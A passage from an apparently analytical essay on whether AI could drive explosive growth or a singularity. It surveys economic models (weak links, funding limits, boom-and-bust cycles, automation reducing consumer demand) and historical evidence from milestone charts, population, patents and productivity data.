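Economists have studied Thorstad's bottlenecks in more detail. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) suggest that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that fast-improving sectors such as farming tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services grow. If the same happens to research tasks, automating most of them may not be enough for explosive growth.

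Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. In a simple version of their model, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If two tasks each have an output of 1 and σ = 1/2, total output is 1/2. If a machine then does one of the tasks in infinite quantity, total output only doubles, to 1.

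That example understates what automation can do, because people can move from the automated tasks to the others. Tadepalli calculates that if they move to where they are needed and AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited, research output could grow by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks automated.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
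| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | about 134,000-fold |

All these ceilings are finite, consistent with the weak-link argument, but some are extremely high. They depend heavily on the value of σ, which economists don't know well. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an existing model of AI automation, and allows values from 0 to 0.83.

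Much of the gain comes from reassigning people. In the 90% row, moving everybody to the remaining tenth of the tasks accounts for a factor of ten in each figure. If people stayed where they were, the ceiling at σ = 0 would not rise. Retraining and reassigning people are a large part of adoption, so slow adoption could keep output far below these ceilings for a long time.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the last weak link. The paper argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee prevents a singularity. This is plausible, but by the formula above, a 1% human share still permits growth of at least a hundredfold. Even if human oversight limits growth, people could still be unable to keep up with the output.

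Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also apply their model to American history. They find that machines' productivity at given tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of private business productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. So most of the gain came from automating more tasks rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. This supports the claim, made in the economic objection, that technology's benefits come through its use. The figures depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when, a method the two economists call a "heroic measurement".

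Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth, though they warn that their numbers may change. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private economy, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after the last weak links are gone.

The gap between the two scenarios shows how much depends on the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. He cites forecasts from an earlier version of the paper, including output only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that even the fastest scenario, with growth of 13% by 2040, is too slow. He expects at least 30% because he thinks automation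 will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

Growth may also be slower than in the simulations, because the model assumes that firms hand a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. Real firms may take years to do so.

Other economists have built models in which weak links do not prevent an explosion. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive as output and data grow, which lets them take over more tasks. People and machines depend on each other at any given level of automation, but people's share of the work keeps shrinking and output becomes infinite at a finite date. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model of linked innovating sectors with a similar result, provided that automation advances fast enough. In both models, the outcome depends on whether and how quickly the weak links disappear. We cannot learn from historical data how the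 last few weak links will behave, because no economy has reached that stage.

Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can damage a whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could run a company. So people may lose control over part of a technology while its economic effects are still small.

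### A cap on finance

None of these models limits how much money investors will provide. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, add such a limit. Their result for capital K has the form

dK/dt ≤ sΠ(K) − δK + λ(1 − κ)K.

Here, s is the share of profit that a company reinvests, Π(K) is the most profit that its capital can earn, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Outside finance per year cannot exceed λ times the existing capital, and a fraction κ of that finance goes to financing costs. The theorem also assumes that profit rises at most in proportion to capital. Under these conditions, capital grows no faster than exponentially in the long run.

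For example, suppose that each year reinvested profit is at most 15% of capital, outside finance is at most 50%, a tenth of which goes on financing costs, and 20% of capital wears out. Capital can then grow by at most 15 + 45 − 20 = 40% a year. These numbers are made up. Jafari and colleagues report no measured values but propose estimating the limits from company accounts and interest rates.

Under the theorem, an exponential limit on capital still allows the double exponential growth that Kurzweil's equations produce when spending grows exponentially. The limit rules out the variant in which spending rises in proportion to knowledge all the way to a mathematical singularity, because spending would have to grow faster than any exponential.

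The theorem also limits capital rather than capability. In the same framework, capability can reach a singularity with no extra resources if each improvement speeds up later improvement more than proportionally. This is close to Tadepalli's case, where better software gets more out of existing chips. Limits on electricity and data transfer guarantee safety only if the improvement from each unit of those resources grows no faster than capability.

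Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that profit has a ceiling set only by capital, however capable the AI becomes. If better AI could earn ever more from the same data centre, profits might exceed any such ceiling, and the proof would no longer apply. The theorem shows how cautious lenders and ordinary diminishing returns could together restrain growth, but it doesn't establish that either will persist.

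### Boom and bust

Limited funding does not necessarily slow growth gradually to a stop. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models a market in which supply, demand and investment affect one another. Sales attract investment, investment increases supply, and supply uses up demand, which then recovers. An "AI winter" is a period when interest in AI and funding for it fall sharply, as they did after the expert-systems boom of the 1980s.

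The first model covers a single technology in a market of fixed size. If investment responds weakly to sales, supply dies out. A stronger response leads to a steady state. Once the response is about five times the minimum needed to sustain supply, the market swings up and down indefinitely, without any outside shock.

Sabin Roman and Francesco Bertolotti then link ten technologies, each connected to about five others, so that demand for one can enlarge the market for its neighbours. They use "diffusion" to mean this spread of a stimulus between technologies, not the spread of adoption through a population. They compared two rates of diffusion, with the investment response set at the lowest level that would sustain a single technology. At the lower rate, the network overshot and then settled down. At a rate five times as high, it went through irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually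 collapsed to zero even though the potential market kept growing.

Diffusion has the opposite effect in a simpler version of the model without supply or investment. In that version, technologies that strongly stimulate one another grow for longer and reach higher levels than those that grow quickly on their own. The instability comes from combining this mutual stimulation with investment that follows sales.

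This means that even if funders depend on users, progress may run well ahead of demand for a while and then fall back sharply, a possibility the economic objection tends to leave out. An observer in the middle of a boom could easily mistake it for permanent acceleration.

But Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to the AI industry, so the model is far from a forecast. They compared the simulated cycles with real data only by eye, noting a resemblance to trade in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital collectibles whose market boomed around 2021. People buy collectibles largely hoping to resell them, whereas many buyers of AI use it for work, so demand for AI may be steadier.

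The model also leaves out expectations. Its investment responds only to current sales, while real investors put in money because they hope for sales years later. Their optimism could make a boom much larger than it is in the model. Patient investors could also keep funding a technology through a slump that would end it in the model.

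## Whether automation could remove its own customers

Most models of runaway progress leave out where customers get their money. Martin Ford, who ran a software business, wrote *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) during the financial crisis. He argues that machines might permanently replace so many workers that the economy would run short of buyers, and that this could stop technological progress long before a singularity.

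### The tunnel of lights

Ford compares the world market to a dark tunnel with about a billion lights floating through it. Each light is a person, and its brightness is that person's purchasing power. Panels on the walls are businesses. When a person buys something, their light dims a little and the panel it touches glows. The business then passes the light on to its employees as wages.

Then machines take over perhaps half of ordinary people's jobs, and the people who lose them cannot find other work. Their lights dim or go out. Owners and top executives shine more brightly at first, because their firms pay less in wages, but soon the panels are competing for fewer buyers. Businesses can't return the machines they have bought, so they cut more jobs, which removes more buyers, and eventually even the brightest lights fade.

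Ford doesn't think the rich can fill the gap. Someone with an hour to sell $50 phones would sell more to a thousand ordinary people than to Bill Gates and Warren Buffett. Exports can't fill it either. The slave economy of the American South survived for two centuries with a poor majority because it sold cotton to outside buyers, which the world as a whole doesn't have. Machines can't fill it because, Ford writes, they "do not participate in the market as consumers".

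Economists call the belief that automation causes lasting unemployment the Luddite fallacy. In the past, automation made goods cheaper, people spent what they saved on other things, and the firms that made those things hired more workers. Ford accepts this history but thinks it depended on machines being tools that made workers more productive and that the average worker could learn to operate. He expects that once machines work on their own in most industries, firms will meet extra demand by buying more machines rather than hiring workers.

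None of this requires machines as intelligent as people, which leads to what Ford calls the technology paradox. Truly intelligent machines and other advanced technologies would cost trillions of dollars to develop, and investors will pay only if they expect a healthy market. But automating routine jobs is easier, so it will happen first and destroy that market, and technology "could essentially kill itself off" before it reaches the most advanced stages.

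The paradox depends on that order of events, which has not held so far. AI systems helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 while most workers still had jobs, and companies were already spending heavily on advanced AI. Ford bet in 2009 that the economy was close to the point where automation would make lasting growth difficult, but the American expansion that began that year became the longest on record. His argument could still apply to later, more expensive steps.

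### The same argument in numbers

Suppose firms in a closed economy sell goods worth 100 a year. They pay 70 in wages, which workers spend in full. The other 30 is profit. Owners consume 10 of it and invest 20. Total spending is 100, so the firms can sell the same amount next year.

Automation now lets firms make the same goods for 40 in wages instead of 70. If owners don't change their spending, sales fall from 100 to 70. Firms save 30 in wages but lose 30 in revenue, so their total profit is still 30. With lower sales they need fewer workers, so total wages fall to 28 and sales to 58. Sales keep falling until they reach 50. If firms then halve their investment because they have too much equipment, sales settle at 33.

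| Case | Wages | Government payments to workers | Owners' consumption | Investment | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Owners' spending unchanged | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Investment halves | 13 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| Owners invest all their extra profit | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Government taxes profits and pays workers 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

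The last four rows have the same degree of automation. Sales collapse only if the money that used to go to workers ends up with people who neither spend nor invest it.

### Who else could buy

Owners tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. In his example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5% and prices fall by 30%, but the lower prices raise demand only slightly, and output falls by nearly half.

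Imas still thinks shrinking output is unlikely, because it would require almost total automation, owners who want nothing new and governments that do nothing, all at the same time. In his example, however, automation does not have to be almost total. With the same small boost from lower prices, output starts to fall once labour's share drops below about 57%. The example leaves out investment, which matters more. When he includes it, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a fall.

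Could owners keep investing on that scale if consumers were buying less? In an online discussion of his book, Ford argued that what machines use up is not final consumption. Steel bought by General Motors, for example, counts towards GDP only as part of the finished car. He is right about steel, but a new robot or data centre counts as investment as soon as a firm buys it, whether or not a consumer ever buys what it makes. Ford answers that firms invest only when they expect consumers to buy later.

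That is true of most firms, but it doesn't have to be. Owners who wanted ever larger fleets of machines could use the ones they had to build more, and buy energy and metal from other owners. Ford writes that production without consumer demand would mean a planned economy, yet these owners would still be trading at market prices. Almost nobody outside this small group would pay for the resulting progress or use it. Ford's paradox is therefore a weaker argument against a singularity that doesn't depend on ordinary customers.

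Falling prices could also help. If all prices halved, spending 50 would buy as much as spending 100 did before. But this would require people to keep spending the same amount of money as prices fell, and their debts would not shrink. Ford adds that manufactured goods are a small part of household budgets compared with housing and health care, and that property rights keep digital products from being free even when copies cost nothing. Imas points out that people don't buy unlimited amounts of a product, such as artificial light, when it gets cheaper, though they keep finding new things to want.

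Ford himself favours taxes and transfers. He proposes that governments eventually pay people an income that rewards things like education and care for the environment, but he worries that politics moves too slowly. The United States Congress was debating health care reform in 2009, 16 years after President Clinton promised it. By then, the internet had gone from obscurity to everyday use. Imas prefers a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's does.

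Governments can also buy AI for military or scientific advantage, and companies may buy it because they fear their rivals. These purchases don't depend on immediate consumer demand, but they still have to be funded from taxes, savings or loans, so if wages shrink, governments have to raise more tax from profits.

AI developers can buy from one another, but these sales help less than the reported revenue suggests. If one company buys computing from another, which spends the same amount on the first company's AI services, both report revenue but neither gains any cash. They still need money from elsewhere to pay for staff and electricity.

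### Weak demand and a smaller share for workers

Central banks can do much more about a slump caused by weak demand than about a lasting fall in labour's share of income. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend all their wages, while capitalists also value wealth for its own sake. In their numerical example, automation raises the economy's potential output by 10% in the long run and cuts labour's share from 60% to 57%.

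If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output rises by the full 10% and workers' total income by about 4.5%. If it holds the real interest rate fixed instead, output falls by about 7% and workers' income by about 12%. Investment, which would have grown in the boom, stays flat because firms expect weak sales, a mild version of Ford's last step.

Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf see two limits to what central banks can do, though they do not predict a slump. Early on, automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so the central bank must tolerate some inflation to bring real wages down. Later, weak consumption may call for interest rates below zero, which the central bank in their model cannot set. Employment subsidies would help with both problems by making workers cheaper to hire and raising their incomes.

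In the good case, labour's share stays at 57%, but it could fall much further. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. If the share fell from 60% to 40%, output would have to grow by half to keep total wages level.

However, real wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. This can happen in the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), where more AI lowers labour's share whenever AI and labour are close enough substitutes. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that sufficiently advanced automation drives labour's share towards zero in every standard model, but questions whether this has to happen. For example, people might still pay to hear human musicians.

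So innovation would not necessarily run out of money if labour's share of income fell, but influence over which innovations get funded would shift from wage earners to owners of capital.

### Why competing firms might automate too much

In the worked example, firms as a group gained nothing by cutting wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why they would do it anyway. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the loss of that worker's spending is spread over all the firms in the market.

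Let s be the saving from automating a job, ℓ the sales that the whole sector loses as a result, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly each further job gets harder to automate. When the results lie between 0 and 1, each firm automates a share of jobs equal to

(s − ℓ/N)/k,

while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is

(s − ℓ)/k.

In one illustration, the wage is 1 and AI does the same job for 0.30, so the saving s is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn in the sector, so the lost spending ℓ is 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although their combined profit would be highest at 35%. By these formulas, automating 65% raises profit by about 1.6% of a wage per original job, while automating 35% would raise it by 6.1%. With a very large number of firms, the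 gain from automation disappears.

Firms that know about the problem will still automate, because each does better by automating no matter what its rivals do. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas find that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits changes this incentive. A tax on each automated job, here about 0.30, would remove it. A basic income would still help with Ford's concern, which is whether people can buy what firms make, even if firms go on automating too much.

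If extra jobs are no harder to automate, firms end up poorer than before AI arrived only when they save less than they lose in sales. In this illustration, that means AI costs more than 65% of a wage. If AI were free, firms would save at least as much as they lost in sales. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that very cheap AI would bankrupt the firms that use it, although it does show workers losing income.

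The result also depends on simplifying assumptions. The model has one sector, one period and identical firms, and it initially assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. If owners spend half their profits there, the automation rate in the illustration falls only from 65% to about 61%, but their spending supports sales. Because the model covers a single period, it can't be used to test whether weak sales would stop firms from investing in better AI.

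Automation could also harm the economy by leaving it with too little saving. Imas describes an earlier model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which automation lowers wages, young workers save less, and the stock of capital shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. A higher saving rate makes people permanently better off in this model, but it would deepen Ford's slump, which comes from too much saving.

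### What has happened to jobs so far

Some large layoffs fit the start of Ford's scenario. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. But a company's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of the cause, and the two economists accept that job losses have not reached the scale their mechanism would need.

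Call centres are a useful test because AI can already do much of the work. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) described overseas call-centre employment as still rising fast. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reported that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while major American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. The article argues that AI is increasing demand for the service by making it more efficient, the historical pattern that Ford expects to end. But most of those years came before modern chatbots, and companies may be moving jobs to cheaper countries while the worldwide total falls.

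These figures cover only the first step of Ford's mechanism, the loss of jobs. Call centres also employ too few people for job losses there to show up in world consumer spending. The 2 million Philippine workers together make up less than a tenth of one percent of the world's workforce. Stronger evidence for the later steps would be a fall in total consumer spending after layoffs across many industries, along with falling profits at the firms that automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider the fall in profits the clearest sign, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. To confirm the technology paradox, investment in AI would also have to fall because customers had lost their incomes. An investment bust that happened because investors had expected too much, while buyers still had money, would not confirm it.

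## Whether long historical records show acceleration

Testing whether progress has sped itself up requires historical evidence, because models only describe what would follow if it did. Researchers have used lists of major events, counts of inventions, estimates of population and output, and the number of researchers behind each advance. Their results conflict, largely because they measure different things.

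### Milestones on logarithmic axes

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plots key events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with the intervals shrinking from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

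Kurzweil adds a chart combining fifteen lists of events, from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, to show that the line does not depend on his own choice of events. The trend is the same, with more scatter. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that all the data came from two of his own articles and were far from independent. One list was Modis's own guesswork. A Nobel laureate gave him another without dates, so Modis added them himself. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others.

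The lists are weakest for recent times. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) explains that of the twelve lists compiled by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format made its dates imprecise. Modis added his own list partly to fill that gap. The most recent part of the trend, which matters most for forecasting, therefore depends heavily on one person's judgement.

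The choice of events is also arbitrary. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) criticizes Kurzweil's chart for including the personal computer but not spaceflight. The chart also omits technologies that the post says had waited decades for serious investment, such as fusion reactors and plasma rockets. A list of inventions that changed the world leaves out those that nobody took up, so it cannot show whether unused inventions are piling up, as they would if innovation were outrunning people.

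### Why the line always points to the present

On Kurzweil's chart, a line rising at 45 degrees means that each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) provides a newer list of human milestones that can be used to check for this pattern. The last two columns below give each gap as a share of the time left, first for a chart drawn in 2000 and then for one drawn in 1800.

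| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Share, seen from 2000 | Share, seen from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 57% | 57% |
| Agriculture, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 46% | 47% |
| Classical thought, democracy | 2,536 | 1,121 | 44% | 48% |
| Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 66% | 76% |
| Renaissance, printing | 487 | 287 | 59% | 100% |
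| Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 52% | – |
| Modern physics | 97 | 46 | 47% | – |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 90% | – |

The gaps shrink from 400,000 years to 46, while the shares measured from 2000 stay between 44% and 90%. That range is narrow enough to produce a fairly straight line on a chart covering many powers of ten. But the line would have been almost as straight on a chart drawn in 1800, and it would have pointed to 1800 instead of 2000.

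If each gap between milestones were a fixed fraction of the time left, infinitely many milestones would occur before the end date. Taken literally, the line therefore describes a mathematical singularity, which Kurzweil does not predict, at whatever date the chart-maker calls the present. The journalist Kevin Drum encountered this problem in *The Singularity* (Drum, 2005). When he extended Kurzweil's line by the missing thirty years, he found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

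Kurzweil replied to Drum that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart, which shows only that the process accelerated in the past. He said a forecast requires plotting time on a linear scale. He is right, so the chart gives no date for the singularity. It also doesn't specifically support his exponential law, because the line would flatten out near the present if milestones had become more frequent at a steady exponential rate.

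Kevin Kelly generalised Drum's point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). He wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. The argument applies to smooth growth, not to a sudden change of kind. In the comments on a 2026 repost of the essay, someone who appears to be Kelly accepted that such a change could come "any day now".

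*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904 and later extended it to human thought. Adams expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that people may keep finding this pattern because of how memory works. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006), he presents his own list of turning points, in which each interval is half the last and history converges around 2040. He then warns readers against the list because he was born in 1963, would like to see the convergence and may have picked events to fit. A historian in 1525 could have made a similar list from Western printing (about 1444), the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the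 Reformation 24 years after that. Continued halving would have given a convergence around 1540.

Schmidhuber conjectures that people and history books may devote equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. If the last 80 years get one chapter, so do the 160 years before them and the 320 before those. Events picked from such a history would seem to accelerate even if important events had always happened at the same rate. This conjecture doesn't show that the acceleration is false. Few people would deny that more changed between 1900 and 2000 than between 10,000 and 9,900 BC, but milestone lists cannot measure the difference.

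### Counting innovations per person

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used a reference book listing 8,583 important events in science and technology, which leaves less room for selective choice than a shorter list. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), he took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number per year by world population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century. He concluded that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He predicted that by 2024, innovation per person would drop below the best rate of the Dark Ages.

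Much of the decline in Huebner's per-person innovation rate comes from dividing by population. His own formula gives a world total of about 21 important innovations a year in 1873 and about 41 around 1980. The per-person rate measures how inventive an average person is, but someone trying to keep up with new technology faces the total, which nearly doubled.

Huebner's limit also follows largely from his choice of a bell curve, which has to fall after its peak. The reference book may also undercount recent inventions, because their importance often takes decades to become clear. This would be the opposite of the bias Schmidhuber describes in historians. Huebner argues that the book instead overcounts recent events. For example, it lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions, many of which added little to the first.

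Huebner also used patents, a less subjective count. Patents granted to US residents, per head of the US population, peaked in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that the rate halved by 1985 but had recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. It has since passed the peak. US Patent and Trademark Office figures for 2019 show about 167,000 patents for inventions of US origin, or roughly 510 per million people, while Huebner's chart never goes above 400. The recovery removes his supporting evidence for a permanent decline, but it is poor evidence of acceleration because patent counts also depend on the law and on how firms use patents.

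### Modis's missing milestones

Modis used the milestone lists to argue against Kurzweil. In his 2002 paper, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He grouped 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and fitted two curves to the results.

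On the exponential curve, the next milestones were due about 13, 20 and 23 years after 1995, and within 25 years they would be arriving five days apart. On the other curve, the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve, the next milestone was due 38 years after 1995, in about 2033, with longer and longer gaps afterwards. The second curve fitted slightly better, but Modis admitted that his statistics left out several sources of error.

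In an update to that paper twenty years later, Modis reported that the milestones the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. This counts against the curve if his judgment of what qualifies as a milestone is sound, but someone else might have counted the smartphone or gene editing.

The update had suggested that a cluster including AI and robotics might be the 2033 milestone. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) instead treats AI as a milestone that has already arrived, comparable to the internet. The 2026 paper dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the S-curve forecast and fifteen years later than the exponential one. Modis now expects the next milestone around 2050, and his fitted curve puts the one after that about 35 years later.

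Modis's turning point has also moved. In 2002 he thought complexity had grown fastest around 1990. His 2026 curve, fitted only to human milestones, peaks at about 2015, between the internet and AI. Both times he placed the start of the slowdown in the recent past, which is the opposite of the problem with Kurzweil's chart.

Under Modis's definition, nobody can know how much complexity AI adds until the next milestone arrives, so he takes its value from his S-curve, not from data. If later historians count AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 as a separate milestone, the gap after 2023 becomes three years. AI's contribution would then be about nine times the highest point on his curve, with no sign of a peak. The AI results since 2021 don't refute the S-curve, but a single decision about which events count as milestones can reverse his conclusion.

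### Population and world output

World population is much easier to count than milestones. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, argued that creatures able to communicate can become more productive as their numbers rise, so a bigger population may grow faster. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958. They found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population itself, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Their formula put world population at about 180 billion divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026, when it would become infinite.

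The formula held up well for a while. It gives about 4.5 billion people for 1987, when there were already 5 billion. That year, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the data diverged from the formula around 2000. For 2020 the formula gives about 26 billion, more than three times the true figure. Its doomsday date passed last month, when the world population was a little over 8 billion.

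The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation for the earlier pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. When better technology raised the food supply, population grew until living standards fell back, and the larger population then produced more ideas. Kremer also tested this without relying on a single fitted curve, by comparing populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

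A single hyperbola may still not fit the whole record. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years. The growth rate then rose gradually, and the hyperbolic phase began only around 1700.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a similar case for output in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He modeled world output as three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and about every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy has not yet reached the industrial rate because, in his model, it still mixes farming and industry. If a new mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every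 9 to 16 days. But Hanson is extrapolating from only two past changes of mode, and he called the suggestion weak.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, revisits hyperbolic growth with a model that allows for random shocks such as plagues and wars. When fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model makes an explosion in output almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not take this as a literal forecast, and he noted that recent growth had been slower than the model predicted.

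Hyperbolic growth should have kept speeding up after 1970, so the slowdown is evidence against that description. Decades of steady growth are normal under the growth-modes description, and they are little help in predicting when the next jump might come.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that estimates of ancient population are too unreliable to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who had no direct measurements of income before modern times, so he inferred it from population growth with a theory much like Kremer's. The result of any test on that series therefore depends partly on the theory used to construct it.

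It is clearer why the hyperbolic growth ended. Richer families had fewer children, so more output no longer meant more people to have ideas. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this the cancellation of the singularity and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. That would restart Kremer's loop, but unlike population growth, it would need investors or someone else to pay for every artificial researcher.

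### The slowdown since 1970 and the price of new ideas

Good economic data begin in the late nineteenth century, and they show acceleration followed by a slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon measures this with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. It has grown about a third as fast since 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970. Gordon thinks electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Computers revived productivity growth from about 1994 to 2004, but it then slowed again.

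Slow productivity growth is a problem for Kurzweil's argument because it came in the decades when computing improved fastest. But productivity figures reflect only technology that firms have put to use, so they do not show that invention slowed down.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In the case of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of nearly 7% a year, which halved it about every ten years.

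Bloom and his colleagues find that a doubling under Moore's law came to need 18 times as many researchers, whereas the cost of a doubling is constant in Kurzweil's equations. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the measure is approximate, but no plausible error would remove an 18-fold rise. They find the same pattern in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. Growth under Moore's law stayed exponential only because companies kept paying for more researchers. This supports the economic objection that progress depends on funders, but the funders also raised their spending for more than four decades.

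In Tadepalli's model AI could outpace this fall, but a record of human researchers cannot show whether it will.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks what the economy should look like if a singularity were approaching. He defines the singularity as a time when economic growth exceeds 20% a year. His model combines labour with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. If information capital can readily replace other inputs, it comes to dominate production and growth keeps rising. Otherwise, the other inputs limit growth. In his example, information capital improves by 10% a year and substitutes fairly easily for labour, and growth rises beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years.

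Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with rapidly falling prices. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, consumers tended to spend a slightly smaller share on such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production.

| What to look at | What an approaching singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found in the United States |
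|---|---|---|
| Ease of replacing labour with capital | Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 |
| Productivity | Faster and faster growth | No, growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | A rise towards 100% | Yes, up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital per unit of output | An accelerating rise | No, a slow fall since 1960 |
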